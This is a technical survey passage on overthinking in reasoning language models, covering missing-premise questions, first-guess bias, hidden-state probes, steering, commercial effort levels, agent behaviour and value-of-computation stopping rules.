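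Developers usually discard traces with wrong answers before distillation, but this doesn't remove unnecessary checks from the traces they keep. The filter may also matter less than they assume. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* that models trained only on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained only on right ones. The trained models seem to have learned mostly how to work through a problem. However, the traces came from Qwen3-4B with thinking off, and the main experiments didn't measure overthinking.

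In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student writes its own traces and the teacher's predictions provide a correction for each token. *Muted Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher given the student's reasoning tends to extend it instead of concluding. The teacher's predictions also tend to match the student's padding, so training does almost nothing to remove it. The paper proposes hiding the reasoning from the teacher and training the student only on what comes after it.

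## Prompts and internal signals that prolong reasoning

The length of a reasoning trace depends on the question as well as the model's training. Removing one number from a school mathematics problem can make a reasoning model write several times as much. Researchers have used changes like this, along with measurements inside the models, to look for what starts a long trace and keeps it going.

### Questions with a missing premise

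*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes questions with exactly one answer and removes a premise needed to reach it. In one example, Kyle pays $19.50 for last year's best-selling book, and the model is asked for the original price but not told the discount. A good response would point out the missing premise and stop, which researchers call abstaining.

They made 582 such questions from GSM8K. The table shows seven of the twelve models they tested, and the first three are ordinary models. The ratio is one length divided by the other.

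| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, premise missing | Ratio | Abstained when premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 0.9 | 44.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 0.7 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% |

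The closest comparison is between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which share a base model. The reasoning model wrote ten times as much about the incomplete questions and abstained about half as often. But a longer trace does not always lead to a made-up answer. When a premise was missing, o1 also wrote much more, yet it abstained more often than any other model.

Fan, Li and colleagues used greedy decoding for the open models, so loops may have inflated some of the averages. This is less likely for OpenAI's models, which ran with their default settings.

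GPT-4o checked each paragraph of the traces for doubt about an unstated condition and found some in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, on average by the second paragraph. In the trace about Kyle's book, DeepSeek-R1 writes that the question gives no discount, then raises the possibility of a standard 25% discount, sales tax or a trick question. However, Fan, Li and colleagues give no figure for complete questions, so it is unclear how often GPT-4o counts routine caution as doubt.

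*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also supports the main finding. It compares seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions and finds that the reasoning models tend to be worse at abstaining. Their reasoning traces are at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) looks for the same information in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. Simple classifiers trained on these numbers could distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, mostly with over 80% accuracy by the end of the trace. By then, though, the model may have already written that the question seems unanswerable, and the classifiers could be detecting that text.

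### A wrong first guess

Hu and colleagues cite *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) as their evidence for a conflict between a model's quick initial answer and its later reasoning. Dang, Li and colleagues call the initial answer an internal bias. To measure it, they made the model answer before any reasoning, 64 times per question with varied prompts, and compared these guesses with its answer after full reasoning. The deviation was the average absolute difference for numerical questions and the share of guesses that differed for multiple-choice questions.

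For example, DeepSeek-R1's first guess for the number of r's in "strawberry" was 2. Its reasoning soon arrived at 3, but it kept checking.

Dang and colleagues split the questions in each dataset in half by deviation. Across three models and three datasets, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with larger deviations. On letter counting and logic questions, most of the extra text came after the first answer, which models reached in about the same number of tokens whatever the deviation. This suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the extra length on those questions, although questions that are hard to guess are often hard to solve.

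The evidence from AIME is weaker because there are only 30 problems, almost all the guesses were wrong, and absolute differences tend to be larger when the right answer is a large number.

To test causation, Dang and colleagues ran two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In the first, they deleted the question from the input as soon as the model gave an answer in its trace. The reasoning after that point was 31% to 54% shorter across five datasets, while accuracy fell slightly on letter counting and rose on the other datasets. Access to the question therefore prolongs reasoning, but the first guess may not be the reason, because deleting the question also prevents the model from rereading it to check its work.

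In the second experiment, Dang and colleagues changed the guess itself by fine-tuning the model on statements that asserted an answer to particular letter-counting questions, with 50 rephrasings for each question. They fine-tuned the control models on statements about other questions.

| Questions | Statements learned | Tokens, control | Tokens, after learning | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, after learning |
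|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with the smallest deviations | Wrong answers | 355.5 | 454.9 | 89.5% | 83.4% |
| 500 with the largest deviations | Right answers | 600.8 | 412.1 | 67.0% | 76.6% |

This is good evidence that a wrong belief about the answer lengthens reasoning, at least for one model on one simple task. The accuracy changes suggest that the statements also affected the reasoning, so some of the extra text may come from new mistakes rather than repeated checks of a right answer.

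Conflict can't be the only trigger, because models still checked their work when the guess and the reasoning agreed. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) provides evidence that simply having an answer can trigger checking. Vitenko used a tool that turns a hidden state into a written description. The description contained the word "answer" about 60% of the time just before a paragraph of doubt, compared with 22.5% before an ordinary paragraph. In 1,000 other traces from Qwen3-1.7B, the forced answer was already right before 42.6% of the doubtful paragraphs, and in 97% of those cases the check left it unchanged.

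Dang and colleagues also tested whether existing remedies remove the effect of a wrong guess. They conclude that the remedies mostly fail, because the relative difference between the two halves stayed about the same or grew. However, the absolute difference in tokens always shrank. Fine-tuning on short solutions, for example, reduced it from 294 tokens to 121, but also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 63.3% to 50.0%.

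### Reading correctness from hidden states

Another possibility is that the model has the information it needs to stop but doesn't use it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, 2025) tested whether hidden states indicate whether an intermediate answer is correct. They split traces at phrases such as "wait" and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that mark from the hidden state at the end of the part.

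The probe's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.84 on the MATH dataset and 0.67 on logic questions. A probe trained on MATH and tested on logic questions reached only 0.63, so there may not be one general signal of correctness.

The probe also had some success before the model had written its answer, but the reported accuracy is hard to interpret. It peaked at 79%, while always predicting "right" would have scored about 77%, the share of this model's intermediate answers on MATH that were right. AUC isn't inflated by a high share of right answers in this way.

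A probe can also achieve a high AUC by detecting which questions are easy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies a different kind of model, compares probes with question difficulty and other simple predictors. Early in the reasoning, hidden states add little to these predictors when answers to different questions are compared. They still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty does not explain the whole signal.

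A model can carry this information and still continue, because the probe is not part of the model and researchers train it separately on answers they have already marked. The model ends its trace only when it generates a special end-of-thinking token. It calculates that token's probability from its hidden states, but this information may have little effect on the result.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore used the probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer that scored above 0.85. On MATH, this cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. An outside program can evidently use the signal, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model itself does.

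The probe's score estimates the "commitment" but not the "verdict", in Zhou, Rong and Lin's terms, so a low score alone doesn't show whether continuing to reason would help.

*ROM* (2026) looks for the point where reasoning becomes redundant. A simple probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states could distinguish the last 20 productive tokens from the first 20 redundant ones in 61 responses to MATH500 problems. The difference remained after controlling for position in the trace. But decoding alone can't show that what the probe detected caused the model to continue.

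### Confident traces and the end-of-thinking marker

Huang, Xia and colleagues, in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models already have a sense of when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides it. Their evidence comes from searching for traces in which the model's choices were probable on average. For a trace of $k$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_k$, the score is

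$$\Phi=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(y_i\mid \text{question},y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

With a search width of four, the program keeps four partial traces and considers the eight most probable next tokens for each. It then keeps the four extended traces with the highest $\Phi$ and repeats. It accepts a trace when the end-of-thinking marker appears among its candidate tokens.

In wider searches, the marker consistently ranked first when it appeared. A second search kept traces based only on the probability of their newest token. As this search widened, the marker tended to rank lower, and accuracy fell as the traces got shorter.

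Huang, Xia and colleagues conclude that sampling one token at a time can miss good endings because the marker may have a low probability as the next token. But for any single partial trace, the two scores must rank the possible next tokens in the same order, because the earlier tokens are the same. The difference must therefore come from which partial traces each search keeps. Ordinary sampling probably misses these endings because it seldom produces the traces that lead to them. This is evidence that a model can produce short traces with confident endings, but not that it signals when to stop partway through an ordinary long one.

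On 100 MATH500 problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 92% with 2,213 thinking tokens using the search with $\Phi$, compared with 84% and 3,126 tokens using random sampling. The saving in tokens is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, because the same model scored 91.6% on all 500 problems with ordinary sampling when the token limit was 32,768 instead of 10,000.

SAGE, the practical version of this search, extends traces by whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. Huang, Xia and colleagues also used it in training to produce two of the eight attempts in each GRPO group. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, average response length in tokens.

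| Model and test | Original | GRPO | GRPO with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 91.6% (3,871) | 92.0% (3,219) | 93.0% (2,141) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 37.1% (12,540) | 38.4% (10,123) | 38.0% (6,583) |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 94.4% (5,640) | 93.6% (4,470) | 95.0% (3,015) |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3% (18,342) | 66.6% (13,981) | 66.6% (10,052) |

Training limited each question and its response to a combined 9,216 tokens, which could explain why GRPO alone shortened the responses. Under the same limit, SAGE shortened them by a further 28% to 35%, and its accuracy was between 0.4 points lower and 1.4 points higher than with GRPO alone.

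### Steering

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it generates text. If adding a vector to those states makes reasoning traces longer and subtracting it makes them shorter, the vector affects trace length and doesn't merely correlate with it.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, predicted the length of a reasoning trace from the hidden state just before its first token. The correlation between predicted and actual lengths was above 0.8 across R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B. This could simply mean that hidden states reflect the difficulty of the problem.

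They then subtracted the average hidden state for the easiest MATH problems from the average for each harder level. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction, and Sheng and colleagues averaged them into one steering vector, $\mathbf{r}$. During generation, they changed each hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at the chosen layers to

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\lambda\mathbf{r}$$

Negative values of $\lambda$ shortened the trace and positive values lengthened it, while the final answer stayed about the same length. The vector also changed the model's score for the end-of-thinking marker, which links the intervention to the decision to stop.

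Shortening the traces generally lowered accuracy. A moderate positive $\lambda$ raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests by 0.5 to 2.4 points, but stronger steering sometimes reduced it. The vector therefore controls how much the model reasons, but not whether the extra reasoning is useful. Sheng and colleagues suggest using it to shorten reasoning on easy problems.

Vitenko tried to target needless checks more directly, using a steering direction taken from 35 points in one trace where the model was about to express doubt. Steering pushed the model to continue with the solution instead. On GSM8K, this cut Qwen3-1.7B's tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. A probe could predict fairly well whether a useful check was about to start (AUC 0.84), but two attempts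 at more selective steering gave no better balance between accuracy and length.

Prompts can work through similar internal changes. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) traces the effect of instructions through a model's layers. An instruction to think quickly first changes the hidden states, then makes summarising words more likely than words that signal a change of direction, and finally makes the model less likely to produce "Wait". Steering the hidden states directly has similar effects.

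### How these causes relate to training

Most of these explanations describe how a trained model behaves, so they are compatible with explanations based on training. A missing premise can trigger a long trace because training has taught the model to keep looking for an answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning uses fully specified questions. It trains models on an additional 120,000 questions with missing premises and rewards useful responses, such as asking for the missing information. The resulting models handle unanswerable questions better and remain competitive on ordinary ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* reports that rewarding efficiency also helps with underspecified questions.

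Fan, Li and colleagues showed that distillation can pass on this overthinking. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses to formulas with undefined variables. The model then wrote longer responses to both complete and incomplete GSM8K questions and abstained less often. There was no comparison model trained on 50 long responses to answerable questions, so it is unclear whether the unanswerable questions mattered or any long responses would have had this effect.

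Probes for the correctness signal worked much better on R1-Distill-Llama-8B than on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that training on long traces strengthened the signal. But rewarding only the final answer does little to train a model to stop when the signal is strong.

Of these causes, internal bias depends least on reasoning training, because a wrong first guess can come from facts the model learned earlier. Dang and colleagues created such guesses with plain statements that contained no reasoning. But a wrong guess can prolong a trace only if the model also tends to recheck its answers, and Dang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage this tendency.

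## Reasoning length in commercial models and agents

Most of the detailed evidence on overthinking comes from open-weight models released in 2025 or earlier. Users of the commercial models in wide use in late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, can choose roughly how much the model reasons but usually can't read the full trace. Overthinking in these models therefore depends partly on the setting a user picks, and outside researchers have fewer ways to study it.

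### From token budgets to effort levels

The earlier control was a thinking budget, which limits the number of reasoning tokens. Google Cloud documents one for models before Gemini 3. If a developer sets no budget, the model adjusts its reasoning length automatically, up to 8,192 tokens. Gemini 3 models have named levels such as "low" and "high" instead. Vercel, a cloud company that offers access to many developers' models, warns that a token budget may cause unexpected performance with Gemini 3 or later. Anthropic has made a similar change. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, fixed budgets are deprecated on the Claude 4.6 models, and Claude Opus 4.7 rejects them.

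Anthropic's *Effort* lists five effort levels for Claude Fable 5.2: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic describes effort as a signal and not a strict budget, so a level makes the model more or less inclined to think without fixing the number of tokens. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking in different models. For example, Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and advises developers to test them again instead of keeping their settings from Sonnet 5.

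With adaptive thinking, the model decides on each request whether to think. According to Anthropic's guide to adaptive thinking, Claude may answer a simple question directly at low or medium effort, but at high effort it almost always thinks first. High is the default for most Claude models, including Fable 5.2, so a developer who never changes the setting will probably pay for some thinking even on trivial questions. That thinking could be anything from a sentence to a page long.

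### Scores at different effort levels

The company Artificial Analysis tests commercial models on a set of demanding tasks and combines each model's results into an Intelligence Index. The table gives the company's results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. The fourth column shows each gain in score divided by the number of extra tokens.

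| Effort | Score | Output tokens (millions) | Points per extra million tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 | 1.14 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 0.41 | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 0.09 | 19.2 |

Raising effort from low to medium accounts for nine of the 14 points gained between low and max. Going from xhigh to max adds two points and uses 22 million more tokens, which is more than the whole run at medium effort used. The scores are rounded, so there may have been a small gain between high and xhigh. Gains also flattened out in the *s1* experiments with budget forcing, so this is one finding from open models that seems to carry over to commercial ones.

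Anthropic similarly advises that Fable 5.2 achieves most of its capability gain by high effort, and that gains above that level are uneven. In its older guidance for Opus 4.7, Anthropic warns that max effort can lead to overthinking on some less demanding tasks and some that require structured output. It doesn't specify whether overthinking means wasted tokens or worse answers.

Higher effort sometimes gives a lower score. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model scores 38 at low effort, 43 at medium, 47 at high, 50 at xhigh and 49 at max. The one-point drop could easily be noise or depend on the choice of tests. On an earlier version of the index, the same model scored 65 at xhigh and 66 at max (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

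Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally said that Fable 5 did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic later corrected this to high effort. A single best result on a long simulation is weak evidence that max effort hurt performance, because small early decisions can affect everything that follows.

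Anthropic's benchmark table for Fable 5.2 may include more cases of overthinking. The table generally uses each model's highest available effort, but Fable 5.2's score on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, is from xhigh effort, and its score on the Remote Labor Index is from high. There is no explanation next to the scores. Fable 5.2 might have scored worse on these tests at max effort, or Anthropic might not have run them at max.

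A score that stays flat as reasoning effort increases can mean that a task is too easy or too hard. Natural 20, a newsletter, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at medium, high and xhigh effort. The score had almost no room to rise, so any tokens added above medium effort didn't improve it. Digital Applied (2026), drawing on the Fable 5 system card, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% on the hardest FrontierCode problems at every effort level. More thinking didn't help there because the model couldn't solve most of the problems. On the same problems, Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max.

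### Token use at similar scores

Models with the same score can differ greatly in how much they write. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) reported that both models scored 53 at max effort, but Astra averaged 27,000 output tokens per task while Fable 5.1 averaged 78,000. Astra was also on the efficiency frontier at every effort level, meaning that no other model scored higher with fewer tokens.

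The other 51,000 tokens aren't necessarily overthinking. The two companies use different tokenizers, so a token isn't the same amount of text for both models. Output tokens also include answers, code and instructions to tools as well as reasoning. The tie depended on the tests, since on later versions of the index Astra scores 57 at max effort and Fable 5.1 scores 49. Some of Fable 5.1's extra text may also have helped on tasks where Astra failed.

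Newer models don't consistently use fewer tokens, either. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 scored four points higher than Fable 5 but used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher than its predecessor with about the same number of tokens. For Gemini 4, Artificial Analysis notes that the Neon model scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task, but a lower cost can come from lower prices as well as shorter responses.

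These totals reveal little about simple questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates tokens per task by dividing a model's total output by the number of tasks, which include fixing software, analysing long documents and solving research-level physics problems. Most of the thinking models that Aggarwal and colleagues tested averaged more than 1,300 tokens on simple questions. If Astra added 1,300 useless tokens to every task in the index, they would make up less than 5% of its 27,000 tokens per task. A model could therefore waste tokens on easy questions and still look efficient overall.

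A model that uses 78,000 tokens on a hard task might still answer an easy question in one line, especially if it can skip thinking. Testing this would require giving current models questions as easy as those used by Aggarwal and colleagues and counting the thinking tokens.

### What outside researchers can measure

That experiment is feasible because commercial services report token counts even when they hide the reasoning. Anthropic charges for all the thinking tokens Claude generates, whether the user sees a summary or nothing. The response includes the thinking token count, and in the guide's example, 312 of the 348 output tokens are thinking. According to Docker, newer Claude models such as Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 show no thinking unless the developer asks for a summary. Deshmukh explains in *AG2 + Gemini Thinking Config Variants* that Google's equivalent option also returns summaries.

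Most of the methods used on open models need more than a summary of the reasoning. A graph of a summary leaves out an unknown number of checks, which is probably why the Gemini models looked so concise in CoTJudger. Truncation experiments need the exact text of the trace and a way to restart the model from the middle of it. Probing and steering need access to hidden states. The companies can run all of these experiments on their own models, but outsiders can't repeat them.

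The closest control to truncation is a cap on total output, but it doesn't force Claude to answer. Generation stops at the cap, so the user may get no answer.

Some commercial models no longer allow a comparison between thinking and non-thinking modes. Thinking is always on in Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, so the lowest available baseline is low effort. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still lets developers turn thinking off, at high effort or below. A result for GPT-6 Astra suggests that low effort can be close to no thinking. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* gives the model a score of 45 with 12 million output tokens without reasoning, compared with 43 and 10.3 million at low effort. This comparison is rough, because the two results may come from different versions of the index and OpenAI doesn't list a "none" setting for this model.

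### Overthinking in agents

An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to read files, run programs or search the web, and decides what to do next based on the results. Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent can overthink by trying to work out through reasoning alone something it could look up or test.

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour in *The Danger of Overthinking*. They collected 4,018 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and had a language model give each attempt an overthinking score from 0 to 10. An attempt scored high if the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of interacting with the software. They describe three patterns:

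- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and does little.
- In rogue actions, it issues several actions at once without waiting to see what the first one did.
- In premature disengagement, it stops because it has predicted how things will turn out, without checking.

Higher overthinking scores correlated with fewer solved bugs, and reasoning models scored higher than ordinary ones. The score doesn't measure reasoning length, though, since an agent that disengages prematurely after very little reasoning can also score high. Task difficulty could also explain the correlation, as it can when longer traces correlate with more failures.

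Cuadron and colleagues avoided that problem in another experiment by comparing attempts at the same bug. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved 21.0% of the bugs at low effort. When they ran it twice on each bug and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%. The score evidently identifies worse attempts, but an agent may have started overthinking because it was already stuck. Asking o1 for more reasoning also made it more successful. With one attempt per bug at high effort, it solved 29.1%, at a cost of $1,400 compared with $400 at low effort.

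Results from 2026 mostly agree. Fable 5 was run on the same FrontierCode problems at different effort levels, so differences in difficulty can't explain its rise. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on GDPval-AA v2, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, scored with Elo ratings as in chess. The model used about eight times as many tokens at max effort as at low, and its ratings at different effort levels differed by up to 407 points. At that gap, the higher-rated level should win about 91% of direct comparisons.

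However, effort changes more than the amount of thinking. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Anthropic's guide to its programming agent, at higher effort the agent also reads more files, runs more tests and gets further before asking the user for help. A higher score could come entirely from this extra activity. Raising the effort might even reduce overthinking as Cuadron and colleagues define it, if the agent spends the extra tokens testing its ideas.

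An agent can also do too little. On GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task at max effort, compared with 45 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was rated about 45 points lower. Astra did better than Sol on most of the other tests, including a programming test on which it scored 59% to Sol's 40%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the number of turns can't be the only explanation for the lower rating.

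Task difficulty probably accounts for much of the correlation between long reasoning and agent failure, and giving an agent more effort on the same tasks usually helps, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that long reasoning is generally the cause. It is harder to establish whether thinking in place of acting does harm, because effort settings change both at once. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has an option that removes the thinking before a response but keeps the thinking between tool calls. For a cleaner test, researchers could run the same tasks at the same effort level with and without this option, and count the tool calls to see whether less planning leads to more testing.

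## Defining overthinking by the value of further reasoning

Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from xhigh to max added two index points and used 22 million more tokens. Whether those tokens were wasted depends on how much the two points are worth to the person paying, so it can't be judged from the token count. A utility-based definition of overthinking makes that judgment explicit by comparing the gain from further reasoning with a chosen minimum.

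### The convergence point

Zhang and colleagues define overthinking as thought that continues after its marginal return drops below a threshold, $\varepsilon$. If $P(k)$ is the model's accuracy when it answers after $k$ sub-thoughts, and $T(k)$ is the amount of thought up to that point, the condition is

$$\frac{\Delta\text{Performance}}{\Delta\text{Thought}}=\frac{P(k+1)-P(k)}{T(k+1)-T(k)}<\varepsilon$$

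They usually count thought in sub-thoughts, so the return is the change in accuracy from one more sub-thought. The convergence point is where the return falls below $\varepsilon$, and any thinking after that point is overthinking.

To measure $P(k)$, they cut traces off after each sub-thought and had the model write only its response. These are their results for the level 3 date questions.

| Model | Threshold (points per sub-thought) | Accuracy after 8 sub-thoughts | Accuracy after 9 | Accuracy with full thinking |
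|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 63.25% | 62.05% | 52.87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 84.76% | 85.06% | 83.84% |

The convergence point is the end of the eighth sub-thought for both models. The ninth lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy by 1.20 points and raised Qwen3-32B's by 0.30, and both changes are below the thresholds. Stopping after the eighth would have been more accurate than full thinking, by 10.4 points for Qwen3-235B and 0.9 for Qwen3-32B.

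The exact position of the convergence point is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 330 questions, so the ninth sub-thought left Qwen3-235B with a net four fewer correct answers and Qwen3-32B with one more. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Qwen3-235B's 10-point gain is too large to dismiss in this way, but some of it may come from the token limit rather than from avoiding bad reasoning. Cutting a trace after eight sub-thoughts lets the model answer even if the full trace would have run out of tokens.

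### The value of computation

The idea of stopping when further thought is no longer worthwhile is much older than language models. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to the 1960s, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve a decision. Russell and Wefald developed the theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning means reasoning about how to reason, including when to stop.

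Its central quantity is the value of computation, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write as

$$\text{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{P(b'\mid c)}\left[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b']-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\right]-\text{cost}(c)$$

Here $b$ is what the agent believes now, $b'$ is what it will believe after computation $c$, and $U(a)$ is the utility of action $a$. The value of $c$ is the expected utility of the best action after the computation, minus that of the best action now, minus the cost of $c$. The agent should stop when no available computation has a positive value.

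Suppose an agent gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. A right answer adds 1 to its utility, and a check subtracts 0.05. The check has a 60% chance of raising the probability of A to 80% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 30%. In the second case the agent would switch to B, which would then have a 70% chance of being right. Its expected accuracy after the check is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 76%, up from 60% without it. The net value of the check is therefore 0.16 − 0.05, or 0.11.

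If the check could instead only move the probability of A to 80% or 55%, the agent would answer A in both cases, its expected accuracy would stay at 60%, and the check would have a value of −0.05. In this theory, a computation is worth doing only if its result might change what the agent does. A check that confirms the answer nine times out of ten can still be worthwhile if it uses little compute and corrects the answer the tenth time.

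An ideal agent never expects a computation to make its decision worse, because it can ignore the result. A language model lacks this protection because whatever it writes stays in its context and can lead it away from a right answer. The gain from further reasoning can therefore be negative, even before accounting for the time and compute it takes.

De Sabbata and colleagues turned the value of computation into a training reward for a chain of thought $z$:

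$$R=\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,\ell(z)$$

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the log-likelihood of the right answer $y$ to question $x$. The last term is a penalty of $\gamma$ for each of the chain's $\ell(z)$ tokens. The model generated four chains for each question, and training used only those with an above-average reward.

De Sabbata and colleagues chose the per-token penalty, $\gamma$, to bring the two parts of the reward to a similar scale, and a user would not choose the same value. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, a chain that raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80% gains about 1.39, which offsets the penalty for only 13 tokens. The trained models averaged 146 and 171 tokens, so many of their chains probably had negative rewards. Training could still work because it only compares chains for the same question.

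Compared with STaR, which trains on chains that reach the right answer regardless of length, the method used 23% fewer tokens on Llama-3.2-3B and 32% fewer on Llama-3.1-8B, while average accuracy was 2.7 and 1.6 points higher. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, so the reduction in tokens is better established than the gain in accuracy. Both were ordinary models whose chains were already short, and a reward that shortens a chain from 220 tokens to 170 may not work as well on one of 10,000.

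### Pricing the remaining tokens

The same reasoning gives a condition for stopping partway through a trace. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and each token costs $\lambda$. After $N$ tokens, stopping has an expected value of $C_t-\lambda N$, where $C_t$ is the commitment. Letting the model finish has an expected value of $V_t-\lambda(N+\mathbb{E}_t[K_t])$, where $V_t$ is the verdict and $K_t$ is the number of tokens still to come. The tokens already spent cancel out. If these are the only two options, the model should continue only if

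$$V_t-C_t>\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t[K_t]$$

Zhou, Rong and Lin state the same comparison as the value of continuing, and point out that stopping can be right even when more reasoning would improve accuracy. Suppose the commitment is 90%, the verdict is 93%, and the model would write another 3,000 tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of $50 per million output tokens, finishing costs 15 cents and adds three percentage points, so it breaks even when a right answer is worth $5. If a right answer is worth $1 to the user, the expected benefit is only 3 cents and the model should stop. If it is worth $100, the expected benefit is $3 and the model should continue.

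When the verdict is below the commitment, finishing the trace is a mistake at any price.

The per-token penalty $\lambda$ plays the same role as Zhang and colleagues' threshold. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) interpret $\lambda$ as the increase in confidence that would justify one more token. They trained stopping policies at several values of $\lambda$, the highest being 0.0002 per token. At Astra's rate, that setting would suit someone to whom a right answer is worth 25 cents.

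In practice there is a third option, which is to continue for a while and stop before the end. Suppose a model's commitment is 50% now, will rise to 80% after the next step, and will then fall back to 50%. Verdict minus commitment is zero, so the condition above favours stopping now, but the best choice is to take one more step. Ehab and colleagues include this option by defining the value of a prefix recursively:

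$$W_t=\max\left\{C_t,\ \mathbb{E}_t\left[W_{t+1}-\lambda\,k_{t+1}\right]\right\}$$

$W_t$ is the value of making the best decisions from step $t$ onwards, ignoring tokens already used, and $k_{t+1}$ is the number of tokens in the next step. The model should stop when $C_t$ is at least as large as the second term.

This differs from stopping once the current answer is likely enough to be right. A fixed confidence cutoff treats two traces with a commitment of 50% identically, even if further reasoning would soon settle the answer in one and make no progress in the other. Ehab and colleagues prove that even the best fixed cutoff can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the attainable value. The proof relies on a constructed problem, so it doesn't show how much a cutoff loses on real traces.

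### Three definitions on one accuracy curve

Here is an invented accuracy curve for one question. The trace has eight sub-thoughts of 250 tokens each, and accuracy dips before rising late on.

| Sub-thoughts completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Return from the next sub-thought (points) | +20 | +10 | −4 | −2 | +21 | +5 | 0 | 0 | |

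The dip could occur because the model finds a mistake, such as a forgotten leap day, before it has worked out the correction. Stopping it at that point would leave it with less confidence in the old answer and no new answer to replace it.

The definitions disagree about where overthinking begins.

| Definition | Overthinking starts | Tokens of overthinking |
|---|---|---|
| Length-based, if the non-thinking answer is right | At the first token of the trace | 2,000 |
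| Length-based, if the non-thinking answer is wrong | Nowhere | 0 |
| First correct prefix | After sub-thought 1 | 1,750 |
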